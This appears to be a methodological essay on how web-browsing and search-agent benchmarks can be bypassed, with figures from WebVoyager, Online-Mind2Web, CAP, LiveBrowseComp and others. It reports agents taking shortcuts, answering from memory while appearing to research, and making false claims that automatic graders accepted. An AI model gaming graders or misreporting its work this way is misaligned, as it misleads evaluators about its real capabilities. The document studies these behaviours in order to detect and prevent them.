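An agent can skip most of a site's controls without leaving the site by opening a direct web address. Many sites put the search words, filters and sort order in the address of the results page. For example, Skim builds an Amazon address that contains the words "blue headphones", a price range from 0 to 10,000 cents and a code for sorting from the lowest price. Opening that address replaces a search, a filter and a sort.

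The agent can also give an answer that only looks right. It might name some blue headphones at $19 without sorting the results, and a grader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the next page had a cheaper pair. Agents also invent details, and Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's automatic grader often passed failed runs because it accepted false claims in the agent's final response. Their own grader, WebJudge, uses screenshots and the list of actions instead of that response.

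### What a search engine alone can solve

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites, some adapted from an older dataset, Mind2Web, and others written by a language model to resemble them. Xue and colleagues tried their crude search agent on 100 of these tasks, spread across the 15 sites. The agent could open pages from Google but couldn't click, type or filter on them. They graded the results by hand and found that it completed 51% of the tasks.

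With 100 tasks, the true share could plausibly be from about 41% to 61%. The result shows that the agents with high published scores could have taken this route, not that they did.

To build their replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues first checked 650 random tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference route. They excluded tasks that were ambiguous, had become impossible or were on sites with strong bot protection. The final 300 consist of 167 original tasks chosen to be as different as possible, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from the related benchmark Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones on busy websites.

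None of these criteria directly excludes shortcuts. When Xue and colleagues ran the search agent on 100 of the new tasks, it still solved 22%, mostly easy ones.

| Difficulty | Steps a person needed | Tasks in the benchmark | Solved by the search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 or fewer | 83 | Nearly 50% |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 143 | 18% |
| Hard | 11 or more | 74 | 3% |

The sample contained about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. Weighting the rates by the benchmark's actual mix gives about 23%, or 69 of the 300 tasks. A benchmark builder could run the same agent on every draft and replace the tasks it solves. This takes one query and one page visit per task, plus the time to grade the answers.

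In the main experiment, Xue and colleagues started each agent on the task's website and told it not to use Google Search. People graded every run. The scores were far below those that developers had reported on WebVoyager. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) collected those reported scores in *Emergence WebVoyager* for an audit of the benchmark.

| Agent | Reported on WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Fall |
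|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 59 points |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 points |
| OpenAI's Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 26 points |

Shortcuts probably explain only part of the fall, because the tasks, the rules and the grading all changed at the same time. Browser Use's developers had removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. The developers had also reviewed only the runs that their automatic grader marked as failed or unknown, so any run it wrongly passed still counted as a success.

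Browser Use could click, type and filter, but it scored only eight points higher than the search agent's 22%. The comparison is rough because Browser Use ran on all 300 tasks and was told not to use Google, but it suggests that a benchmark should publish a search-agent baseline next to its main results.

Scores have since risen sharply. Steel's *online mind2web*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists 97.0% for an agent from Browser Use, 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.5% for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Open-source results reported in 2026 are lower. *Avenir-Web* (2026) reports 53.7% for an open-source agent that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and *BrowserForge* (2026) reports 38.0% for a nine-billion-parameter model.

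These figures don't form a reliable ranking. Steel warns that the Browser Use and OpenAI scores come from different judges and aren't directly comparable. Princeton has paused adding new models to its HAL leaderboard, which has its own *Online Mind2Web* page. The best scores are now so close to 100% that the benchmark can no longer separate the leading agents well.

### When the agent leaves the site

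A shortcut can also make an agent fail. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025) contains 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites. The best agent tested completed 22.2% of them, while people completed about 90% of the tasks they attempted. The paper lists shortcut-taking as one of the agents' typical failures. One agent had to find the number of releases by a musical artist on MusicBrainz, an online music database. It couldn't get the number there, so it searched the web and gave a total from Wikipedia. The total was wrong because Wikipedia counted only unique releases, while MusicBrainz counted all of them.

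If both sites had counted the same way, a grader who saw only the number would have passed the answer. A task author can therefore make answers from outside the site less useful by asking for a value that the site calculates in its own way. The task then has to name the site or define the value, since "how many releases" could reasonably mean either count.

WebVoyager usually left the site unstated. Akkil and colleagues had two annotators audit all 643 tasks and found 11 faults in the benchmark and in how researchers ran it. Several make runs hard to reproduce, such as fixed dates that have passed. Others allow or hide shortcuts:

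- The starting page suggests a website, but nothing requires the agent to stay there. One task asks for a vegetarian lasagne recipe with zucchini and at least four stars, and any recipe site or search engine would do.
- About 15% of the tasks ask for facts that a model probably knows or that a simple search finds, such as the men's 100 metres world record.
- Terms such as "high-rated" leave annotators to decide what counts as success, so a plausible answer may pass without meeting any definite standard.
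- Some developers checked the runs marked as failures more carefully than those marked as successes.

The audit's 15% is far below the 51% that the search agent solved. The figures measure different things, because the audit counted tasks that looked too easy for a web agent, while Xue and colleagues counted tasks that a crude agent actually completed. Still, the gap suggests that reading tasks is a poor substitute for trying the shortcut. For example, a request for a recipe with particular ingredients seems to test the use of a site's filters, but a Google search can answer it.

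Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each task names its website, and an agent that finishes on another site fails. The researchers also replaced tasks that didn't need a browser and wrote explicit success criteria. Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. Because the rules and tasks changed together, the lower overall score doesn't show how much the site rule contributed.

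### Making each site depend on the last

Another defence is to link several sites so that the agent needs a result from one before it can use the next. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 420 such tasks on 108 websites. A language model drafted them from descriptions of what each site can do. Removing any site was supposed to make the task impossible to complete, and the agent was supposed to have to discover the information it carries between sites rather than read it in the instructions.

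In one acceptable draft, the agent has to find five artworks on Greek mythology at the Getty museum, then educational videos about each figure in those artworks. The agent can't know which figures to search for until it has chosen the artworks. In a rejected draft, the agent has to check flu levels on a public health site, find ingredients that boost immunity on a medical site and then look for recipes. The flu level doesn't affect the later steps, so an agent could skip checking it.

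A task is also easier to guess when it has few possible results. In another approved example, the agent must find indoor oven recipes if rain is likely or the air is polluted, and outdoor barbecue recipes otherwise. If both outcomes are equally likely, an agent that never checks the weather has an even chance of picking the right kind of recipe. The museum task is harder to guess because the artworks could show many different figures.

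Eight annotators reviewed 600 drafts and passed 512. A team of twelve then reviewed the finished tasks. Annotators carried out each task on the live websites and, according to Xu and colleagues, confirmed that the required operations had no reliable shortcut. The annotators were computer science graduate students who earned $1 per task. When the same twelve students later did the tasks as a human baseline, they took an average of 16.3 minutes per task. At that pace, they would earn less than $4 an hour, which leaves little incentive to look for unusual shortcuts.

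CAP also tries to catch bypasses during grading. A language model turns each task into a tree of small checks, and a judge program opens the pages that the agent cites to see whether they support its claims. Some checks are critical. For a group of checks,

score = 0 if any critical check fails; otherwise, the average of the non-critical checks

A group scores 1 if all its checks are critical and all of them pass. A task counts as a full success only if every check passes.

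Xu and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that guesses, plain searches and direct addresses all fail this grading. A cited page can show that a fact is true, but not how the agent found the page. In their example, one check is whether the agent sorted research papers by number of citations. The judge is given only the answer and the cited pages, so it can confirm that each paper has more than 100 citations but not that the agent used the sort button. An agent that found the same papers through Google could give the same links.

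The example also shows how hard it is to write a fully linked task. The task is to find five classic science fiction films about artificial intelligence or dystopia, then reviews, related novels, research papers and videos. Most language models can name five such films and open their pages without using the film site's filters. The research papers don't depend on the films, and no later step uses the papers, much like the flu level in the rejected draft.

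To test the judge, Xu and colleagues compared it with a human grader on 100 answers. The two agreed on 96, and the judge passed the other four while the human rejected them. The judge passed only 17 answers in total, so the human rejected almost a quarter of the answers it passed. For a benchmark with few successes, this rate is more useful than overall agreement.

The best agent fully completed 8% of the CAP tasks, and people completed 10%. People typically failed because they missed one requirement in a long task, not because they couldn't carry out a step. Requiring every check to pass limits shortcuts, but it also means that a lot of competent work fails.

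### Naming the site or checking its final state

Xue and colleagues' instruction not to use Google works only if the agent obeys it. Akkil and colleagues' rule is firmer because a result from the wrong site counts as a failure. A benchmark builder can go further and have the browser block every site that isn't on a list. The list must include the other domains that the permitted site needs for images, logins and scripts. None of these restrictions stops an agent from going directly to an address on the permitted site or answering from memory.

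When a task changes something on a site, a program can check the site's final state. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, the agent must delete a review by the user "scammer Yoke" from a shop's product page. After the run, the program can check the shop's database to see whether the review is gone. The agent can't pass this check by using a search engine or by claiming that it deleted the review. The program should also confirm that the other reviews are still there.

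This check usually requires a copy of the site that the researchers control, and it doesn't work for lookups, which leave the site unchanged. Automatic rules can also reject successful runs. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on self-hosted sites, where human graders passed 55.1% of the runs by an agent based on Claude 3.7 but the official rules passed only 30.8%.

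| Defence | Outside search engine | Direct address | Answer that merely looks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent not to search | Stops it if the agent obeys | No effect | No effect |
| Failing results from the wrong site | Catches it if the grader sees the route | No effect | Little effect |
| Blocking all other sites | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Linking sites and checking cited pages | Makes it harder, but a found page can still pass | Makes it harder, but a correct page can still pass | Catches unsupported claims |
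| Checking the site's final state | Stops it for tasks that change something | No effect | Catches it for tasks that change something |
| Reviewing actions and screenshots | Reveals it | Reveals it | Catches most cases |

Reviewing the actions is the only one of these defences that directly shows whether the agent used the controls, but it is also the most laborious if people do it. WebJudge automates the review and agreed with human graders on about 86% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini model.

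### Whether a faster route should count

A user who wants cheap headphones doesn't care whether the agent used the price filter. If an agent can reach the right page in one step, lowering its score for skipping the menus seems to punish good work.

Wong and colleagues' measurements support this objection. They profiled three agents on 151 WebVoyager tasks. In the median task, two thirds of the steps only moved the agent between pages. For 55.8% of the tasks, a plain download of the right page contained everything needed, so the agent didn't need a browser. For nine tasks, they also wrote programs that opened the right addresses directly. These programs were as accurate as an ordinary agent, ran 67% to 95% faster and cost 18 to 101 times less.

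Automating the method reduced the savings. Skim analyses each site beforehand, builds a web address for each new request and checks whether the result fits. If it doesn't, an ordinary browsing agent takes over from the page that Skim reached. This cut the median time by about a third and roughly halved the cost, with no loss of accuracy. But only 12.6% to 45.3% of tasks, depending on the set-up, finished without the browsing agent. Skim also leaves out purchases, form submissions and other tasks that change something, because a mistake could be irreversible.

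The objection is right about many lookups, but an agent still needs skill with websites when the fast route fails. Akkil and colleagues add that companies often limit agents to approved websites, where a general search engine may not be available.

Benchmark designers should decide whether they are testing outcomes or use of the interface. An *outcome test* measures whether the user gets the right result, so it should count any permitted route to that result as a success, including a search engine or a direct address. An *interface test* measures whether the agent can operate a site's controls. If the agent gets a correct result by bypassing those controls, the test shouldn't count it as a success, because it provides no evidence about the skill. It isn't good evidence of failure either, since the agent might have been able to use the controls.

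Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 60 through the site's controls and 15 through a bypass, and fails the other 25. Its outcome score is 75%. Its interface score is between 60% and 75%, depending on how many of the 15 it could have completed with the controls. Rerunning those 15 with the bypass blocked would determine the interface score without repeating the whole benchmark.

Online-Mind2Web mixes the two kinds of test. Its tasks are ordinary requests, but WebJudge's instructions require the agent to use a sort function for words such as "cheapest". Typing every requirement into a search box counts as a failure, and so does filtering for prices under $25 when the task's limit is $50. The rules make an exception if the page already displays every item. An agent that reads three pages of unsorted results and correctly picks the cheapest item could therefore fail, even though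 the user would get the right product. These rules are reasonable for an interface test, but the score understates how often users would get what they wanted.

The two kinds of test need different information next to the score:

| | Outcome test | Interface test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted routes | Which tools and websites the agent could use | Which websites it could use, whether direct addresses counted, and whether software enforced the limits |
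| Grading | How the grader confirmed that the result was correct | Which controls the agent had to use and how the grader confirmed that it used them |
| Bypasses | The score of a simple search agent on the same tasks | The number of correct results reached through a bypass, separate from successes and failures |
| Effort | Time and cost per task | Steps per task, compared with a person's |

Akkil and colleagues recommend that developers also publish videos or complete screenshots of the runs. These are especially important for interface tests, because they let other researchers check which route the agent took. For outcome tests, they still help researchers find invented answers, and count how many successes came from a search engine if someone later wants to use the scores as evidence of browsing skill.

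## Removing questions that models answer from memory

Blocking websites and reviewing clicks can't stop an agent from answering from memory. A language model may not need to search at all for an answer that would take a well-read person ten searches to find, and the agent's run can still look like research.

### Guessing first and searching second

Deng and colleagues' question about the legendary queen begins with a coastal town where "a mechanical marvel from the age of telegraphy" still stands. A solver who knew no history would have to find the town, then the conqueror associated with it, and eventually the queen. The agent that proposed Cleopatra before its first search skipped the town because it had connected the other clues to Caesar and the battle of Actium.

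A run in which the model guesses the answer from memory and then checks it may still include many searches and end with good sources. The guess doesn't have to be certain. If the model recalls five candidates and each takes two searches to check, it needs at most ten searches, however long the intended route is.

A model can answer a question from memory if its training text included the question with its gold answer. It can also do so if the training text covered the subject elsewhere, as with Cleopatra, who appears in many books. Keeping the questions secret prevents the model from memorising the benchmark, but its training text may still include the pages that the question's author used.

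A benchmark builder can distinguish memorisation of a question from general knowledge of its subject by writing an unpublished question about the same fact with different clues. A model that answers both without searching is probably using general knowledge of the subject, while one that answers only the published question has probably memorised it. The builder has to remove the published question in either case, but the result shows whether a replacement on the same subject would be any better.

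### Taking away the search tool, then the evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* reports three experiments on how much agents depend on memory, including one in which six models answered questions from four benchmarks without tools. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest on BrowseComp, at 44.5%, and Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, so a model could score 44.5% with as few as 11% of its attempts correct. The scores therefore indicate how many questions a model might be able to answer from memory, not how it would score on a single try.

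With search and the same four attempts, MiniMax's BrowseComp score rose 28.5 points, from 44.5% closed-book to 73.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. The scores with search don't show that MiniMax answered more than twice as many questions closed-book.

Another experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. Annotators had marked the documents relevant to each question, an average of 6.1 per question according to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026). The LiveBrowseComp researchers removed all of these documents from the search index, leaving irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could still search, but on average they solved only 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. With no search tool, the same six models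 had solved 26.1%.

In more than half of each model's queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document, and this share passed 60% late in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

### Other explanations

The paper concludes that agents mostly search to confirm their own guesses, and that broad knowledge, not just contaminated training data, makes this possible. The closed-book scores can't separate those two causes, because a model that had memorised leaked answers could get the same scores. BrowseComp has been public since 2025, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that its answers have leaked into public data.

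The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may be partly due to the instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to make a best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation, so a model that followed both would guess only in the closed-book condition. This wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two Kimi models had a different search prompt and lost an even larger share of their closed-book score. The hard negatives may also have supplied convincing wrong answers.

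Dropping a guess can also be reasonable. According to the paper, a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its searches find no support. But suppose a guess has a 25% chance of being right, and that searching finds support for a right guess 90% of the time and never for a wrong one. If the agent finds no support, the chance that its guess is right falls to 0.025 / 0.775, or about 3%. The agents weren't told that the documents had been removed, and on the ordinary web they would usually be right to drop the guess.

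The origin of the queries is also ambiguous. Someone looking for Tobias Renn's last staffed lighthouse might search for "automated" because the word seems likely to appear on a useful page. That word comes from the searcher's own reasoning, but it isn't evidence that they know the answer.

Three more runs would settle much of this: a closed-book test with the search prompt, a search with the evidence removed and the closed-book prompt, and the same search with the hard negatives removed as well.

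### Writing questions about recent, obscure facts

To find facts that models wouldn't know, the researchers drew on six constantly updated sources covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They discarded any event whose core facts were available more than 90 days earlier.

They then scored the remaining events for obscurity. Films scored higher if they had few votes, low popularity and no box-office revenue. For news, a language model rated each article's geographic audience, the fame of the people or organisations in it, and its effect on society. The filter dropped junk pages and global headlines, and cut the number of articles from about 459,000 to about 1,000.

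For some sources, the filter seems to favour prominent events instead. Sports matches scored higher if attendance was above 50,000 or the name included a word such as "championship", and earthquakes scored higher for greater magnitude. Questions about these events probably depend more on recency to keep models from answering them from memory.

Human authors wrote the 335 questions, each with at least one clue from the 90-day window. Verifiers searched for an older substitute for each recent page in the author's evidence and discarded the question if they found substitutes for all of them.

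This rule ensures that some of the evidence is recent, but the answer can still be old. One published example asks for the year of a vulnerability in an email marketing tool. The recent clue describes a similar vulnerability from 2026, but the answer is 2020. A model that remembers the older vulnerability, which involved two PHP files with very similar names, can answer without the recent clue. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this in EvoBrowseComp by requiring the answer to depend on a fact from 2026.

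### Lower scores and changed rankings

Without tools, all 11 models tested scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp, which means fewer than seven correct answers each. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than on BrowseComp. That is a wider range than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract. The cluster of questions that agents solved in very few turns on BrowseComp largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

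The researchers also had people attempt questions from both benchmarks and required them to try for at least two hours before giving up. People solved 31% of the questions on LiveBrowseComp and 30% on BrowseComp. This makes it less likely that LiveBrowseComp's questions are simply harder, although agents may struggle with things people find easy, such as navigating a database.

If memory explained the lower scores, the models that knew the most BrowseComp answers should have fallen the furthest. The paper gives the necessary figures for six models:

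| Model | Closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus, any of four attempts | BrowseComp with search, average | LiveBrowseComp with search, average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 points |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 points |
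| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 points |

MiniMax answered almost twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar closed-book scores, but the drops in their scores differed by 11 points. Six models are too few to be sure, but something besides memory probably contributed to the drops.

Model rankings changed less between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp than the paper implies. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and concludes that rankings on older benchmarks don't reliably carry over. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without that model, the correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is about 0.92.

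### Why recency isn't enough

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) wrote the questions in *LIVENEWSBENCH* about events in November and December 2025, but chose the events from Wikipedia's list of major current events instead of looking for obscure ones. On 200 human-checked questions, models scored between 3.5% and 21.5% without internet access. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models answered the CIA, apparently inferring it from the agency's history of covert operations abroad.

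Fixed questions whose answers change over time offer even less protection against recall from memory. On FreshQA, an older benchmark of this kind, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of the questions offline. Many of the answers change slowly or predictably, so old knowledge is often still correct.

EvoBrowseComp combines recent facts with a filter that removes well-known older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still answered 9.0% of the English questions and 14.0% of the Chinese ones without tools. DeepSeek-V3.2, which dates from December 2025, answered 6.3% and 10.3%, even though every answer was supposed to depend on a fact from 2026. It must have inferred or guessed some of these answers, unless some of the supposedly new facts were older.

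### A closed-book screen

Even questions about recent events therefore need a closed-book test. It is cheap because each attempt takes a single model call. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Give the question to at least three of the strongest models, from different developers, with all tools turned off.
2. Ask each model for its best guess and for any people, places or works it identified along the way. Repeat this four times.
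3. Ask each model once for its five likeliest answers.
4. Drop or rewrite the question if any model gives the gold answer in at least three of its four attempts, or gives it even once with the right intermediate names.
5. Read the model's reasoning if the gold answer appears less often, or only in the list of five.
6. Test the remaining questions on another strong model that took no part in the screening, and publish its closed-book score.

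A weak model in the first step would miss many questions that a stronger model can answer from memory. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieval, and the smaller Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. If a builder removed every question that Qwen answered, DeepSeek would still answer at least 22% of the rest without retrieval.

*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reason over long contexts, used a more lenient screen. Three models attempted each question and could abstain when unsure. *RECON* removed the 190 of 1,604 questions that at least two models answered correctly. Letting models abstain reduces lucky guesses, but it doesn't suit a search benchmark well because an agent with a search tool can check a guess it isn't sure of. The screen also keeps questions that only one model can answer from memory, which gives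 that model an unfair advantage.

The last step matters because removing the questions that the screening models answer from memory guarantees that those models will score low on the rest. *RECON* makes this point about its own closed-book scores.

### Lucky guesses

When a question has few possible answers, a model may find the right one by chance. With *k* equally likely answers and *n* independent random guesses, the chance of at least one correct guess is

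1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*

| Possible answers | Right at least once in four attempts | Right at least three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| 2, such as yes or no | 94% | 31% |
| 10, such as the years in a known decade | 34% | 0.4% |
| 12, such as the months | 29% | 0.2% |
| 50, such as the US states | 8% | under 0.01% |

Dropping every question that a model answers correctly even once would therefore remove about a third of the questions whose answer is a year in a known decade, even if no model knew anything about them. Requiring three correct attempts mostly avoids this, but it also misses real knowledge. A model that recalls an answer in half of its attempts will meet the threshold only 31% of the time. The procedure therefore includes reading the reasoning behind correct answers that fall short of this threshold.

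Repeated attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to make the same guess each time. It may give the right month four times without having learned anything about the event. Asking for the intermediate names helps distinguish recall from a lucky guess. A model that names the Slovenian novelist, her piano teacher and the festival has clearly memorised more than one that gives only the right year.

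A model that answers correctly without searching may know the answer, even when the question has only a few possible answers. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) had six models guess the answers to questions about a document collection without seeing the documents. Chance would have given them correct answers to about 3% of all the questions. But on questions with two options, such as yes-or-no questions, the models were right more than half the time, so they probably knew some of the answers.

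A correct educated guess, such as the CIA, is a good reason to reject a question, because an agent can make the same guess and then confirm it. A correct answer is a false alarm only if the model guessed at random. Where possible, the question writer should make lucky guesses less likely by asking for something with more possible values, such as a full date instead of a month.

### What survives the screen

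A closed-book screen removes questions about facts that many pages repeat, which leaves mostly questions about obscure facts. Benchmark builders can save effort by starting with obscure subjects. Deng and colleagues prefer subjects without an English Wikipedia page and drop those with too little evidence elsewhere.

Obscure subjects often have few connections, which makes it hard to write questions about them with several steps. *SearchArt* (2026), a system that generates training questions, starts from subjects with few links in a graph built from Wikipedia. It then follows random paths from each one and deals with the lack of connections by favouring paths that lead to well-connected areas.

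Using obscure subjects also makes the benchmark less representative. A high score on questions about little-known films and minor software flaws is weak evidence that an agent can research a well-known company, which would require sorting through far more material. Mistakes in the gold answers are harder to catch when only one or two pages cover the subject.

Screening can raise the share of questions with wrong gold answers. If the gold answer is wrong, a model that knows the true answer appears to fail, so the question stays in the benchmark. If 30 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong gold answers and the screen removes 400 questions, all with correct answers, the error rate rises from 3% to 5%. A person should therefore recheck the remaining answers after screening.

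### Repeating the test for new models

A question that today's models can't answer from memory may have to be removed later, because newer models remember more. Wang and colleagues plan to test each year's most advanced models on EvoBrowseComp without tools, remove the questions that most of the models answer correctly, and generate new ones from more recent facts.

Zhang and colleagues promise quarterly updates for LiveNewsBench. Their largely automated system produced a release of more than 1,000 questions for an estimated $700, so they can afford to replace the questions often.

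Replacing LiveBrowseComp's questions would take much more work because people write and check them all. Its paper gives no schedule for replacing them, and there appears to be no updated version as of December 2026. The benchmark dates from May 2026, so even its newest facts are now more than six months old. The closed-book scores below 2% apply only to the models tested then. Anyone who tests a newer model on LiveBrowseComp should rerun the closed-book test and report the result next to the search score.

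After questions are removed, new scores can't be compared with old ones. If the builder has kept each model's answers to individual questions, they can recalculate the older models' scores on the remaining questions without running those models again.

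## Reviewing drafts and running a trial agent on them

Each check so far covers one kind of fault, and the question's author can do most of them alone. But authors overlook ways of solving or reading a question that they didn't intend. So before accepting a draft, a benchmark builder needs other people to review it and a search agent to attempt it.

### Three rounds of human review

For QuestBench, 85 students wrote 256 questions covering 14 fields in the humanities and social sciences. Its review process is unusually detailed. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* describes a preliminary screening followed by three rounds of review, each with two reviewers who don't see each other's assessments.

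The screening removes drafts that rely on private or paywalled sources, have more than one reasonable reading, or are easy for a baseline model. It also removes drafts for which no model makes a meaningful attempt to search, because the wording may not make clear what the solver has to find. The review rounds then follow in a fixed order:

| Round | What the two reviewers do | If the draft fails |
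|---|---|---|
| Answer | Find authoritative sources for the gold answer on their own, and look for other correct answers | The organisers remove it |
| Grading criteria | Score sample responses to see whether the criteria give consistent results | The author revises the criteria, and the draft returns to the answer round |
| Shortcuts | Try several search wordings to see whether one leads straight to the answer | The organisers remove it |

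If two reviewers still disagree after a revision, the organisers drop the draft. This rule loses some sound questions but avoids keeping bad ones. It is arguably too lenient in the shortcut round, where a disagreement usually means that one reviewer found a shortcut the other missed, and one working shortcut is enough to show that the draft is faulty.

A builder with few reviewers could look for shortcuts before checking answers, because a few searches take minutes, while finding authoritative sources for an expert question can take an hour. But any later fix to the question may make a second answer correct, so the answer round has to be repeated after every change to the wording.

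QuestBench doesn't report how many drafts it started with or how many each round removed, so readers can't tell how many shortcuts its reviewers caught. *K-BrowseComp* gives these counts for its machine-written questions. Of 268 drafts, 168 failed, most of them because a plain search brought up the answer. At least one of two test models could solve 66 drafts. Recording these numbers takes almost no effort, and every benchmark builder should publish them.

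The grading round seems to have worked well. When responses needed scoring by hand, two annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But consistent grading doesn't fix an outdated gold answer. One QuestBench question asks for the crime in the Criminal Code with the same article number as a certain provision of the Civil Code. The gold answer is the name the crime had before a 2024 amendment, and only an exact match earns points, so models that gave the current name scored zero. The paper treats this as a failure to track versions of the law, but the translated question doesn't ask for the old name.

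GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate on QuestBench (57.58%), and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest (7.81%). A pass means at least 60 points out of 100. GPT-5.5's rate can't come from one run on each of the 256 questions, because 147 passes would give 57.42% and 148 would give 57.81%. The rates for the other newer systems don't match a whole number of passes out of 256 either, so they probably come from smaller samples.

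### Human tests with a time limit

Reviewers who know the gold answer can't easily judge how quickly a stranger would find it, so some builders give the question to people who haven't seen the answer and set a time limit. Wei and colleagues asked BrowseComp's writers for questions that another person couldn't solve within ten minutes, and a second person tried some of them. *LiveBrowseComp* gives each question to three people and drops it if any of them solves it within 30 minutes.

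Three testers are much more likely than one to find a shortcut. If each has a 40% chance of finding it in the time allowed, one tester misses it 60% of the time, but all three miss it only 22% of the time. A longer time limit also catches more shortcuts, but it removes some sound questions that a skilled searcher can answer by the intended route in 25 minutes. The time alone doesn't show whether a tester used a shortcut or the intended route, but LiveBrowseComp's testers record the pages they visit, so a builder can check.

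The cost is moderate. At LiveBrowseComp's rate of about $9.60 an hour, three people working for 30 minutes each cost $14.40 per surviving question, or about $4,800 for all 335. The test works only if the testers keep trying, because one who stops after five minutes produces the same result as one who searches hard and fails. LiveBrowseComp required its question writers to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions before starting. A builder could set testers a similar task and mix in a few questions with known shortcuts to check that they are still making an effort.

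Human tests with a two-hour limit measure how hard the questions are for people. For EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues had six people attempt 100 questions each, and they solved 22%. A low score like this doesn't rule out shortcuts, because an agent may find a short route that no person tried.

A high failure rate also doesn't show that the gold answers are right. Wang and colleagues therefore gave reviewers the evidence for a random sample of 400 EvoBrowseComp questions. For 87.8% of them, the evidence was correct and supported the answer, and the question was unambiguous and consistent with the evidence. If the other questions are similar, almost 100 of the 800 have some fault in their wording or evidence.

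### Three measures from a trial run

A trial agent is a search agent that attempts draft questions before release. It can run far more searches than a human tester, and its trajectory shows exactly how it reached the answer. Deng and colleagues take three measures from each successful trajectory:

- the number of retrieval calls the agent made;
- the round in which the gold answer, or another name for it, first appeared, either in a retrieved result or in the model's visible text;
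- whether the model named the gold answer before any retrieved result contained it.

A round is one turn of the model and can include several retrieval calls. Round 0 is everything before the first call. The model itself named Cleopatra in round 0. The Samoan holding company appeared in round 1 and Jack Munro in round 2, both in search results.

The measures point to different faults. Few calls suggest a short route to the answer. If the answer appears early in a run with many calls, the agent may have found it quickly and spent the remaining calls checking it. If the model names the answer before it appears in the search results, the model probably remembered or guessed it. A closed-book test may have missed this because the model needed the context of a search plan to make the connection.

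None of the measures is conclusive. A year or a country can appear on a page by chance, and a list of candidates can include the right answer without identifying it. If the answer appears early, that is a reason to read the trajectory before judging the question.

To test the third measure, Deng and colleagues had three annotators read 200 shuffled trajectories without seeing which ones the program had flagged. The annotators found that the model had named the answer first in 89 of the 100 flagged trajectories and in three of the 100 the program hadn't flagged. At these error rates, if the program flagged 20 of 100 trajectories in a new dataset, about 18 of the flags would be right and it would miss about two other cases. The total would therefore be almost exactly right, even though some individual flags would be wrong. The annotators judged only the order of events, so the check doesn't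 show whether the model remembered the answer or inferred it from the clues.

### Long searches with early answers

A long run does not necessarily mean that a question is hard, though builders often treat it as a sign of difficulty. Deng and colleagues tested this assumption on 200 questions from each of six open-source training sets and 200 from FORT, their own question-writing system. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful runs on one of these training sets, OpenSeeker, averaged 50.2 retrieval calls. But the answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average, and in 20.0% of these runs the model named it before it had appeared on any page.

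The answers' early appearances suggest that the agent often spent most of its run on an OpenSeeker question checking an answer it had already seen, even though the questions look demanding by length alone. Calls and rounds are different units, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the number of calls spent on checking.

Deng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-397B:

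| Question set | Round of first appearance | Retrieval calls | Model named it first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.6% | 99.0% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
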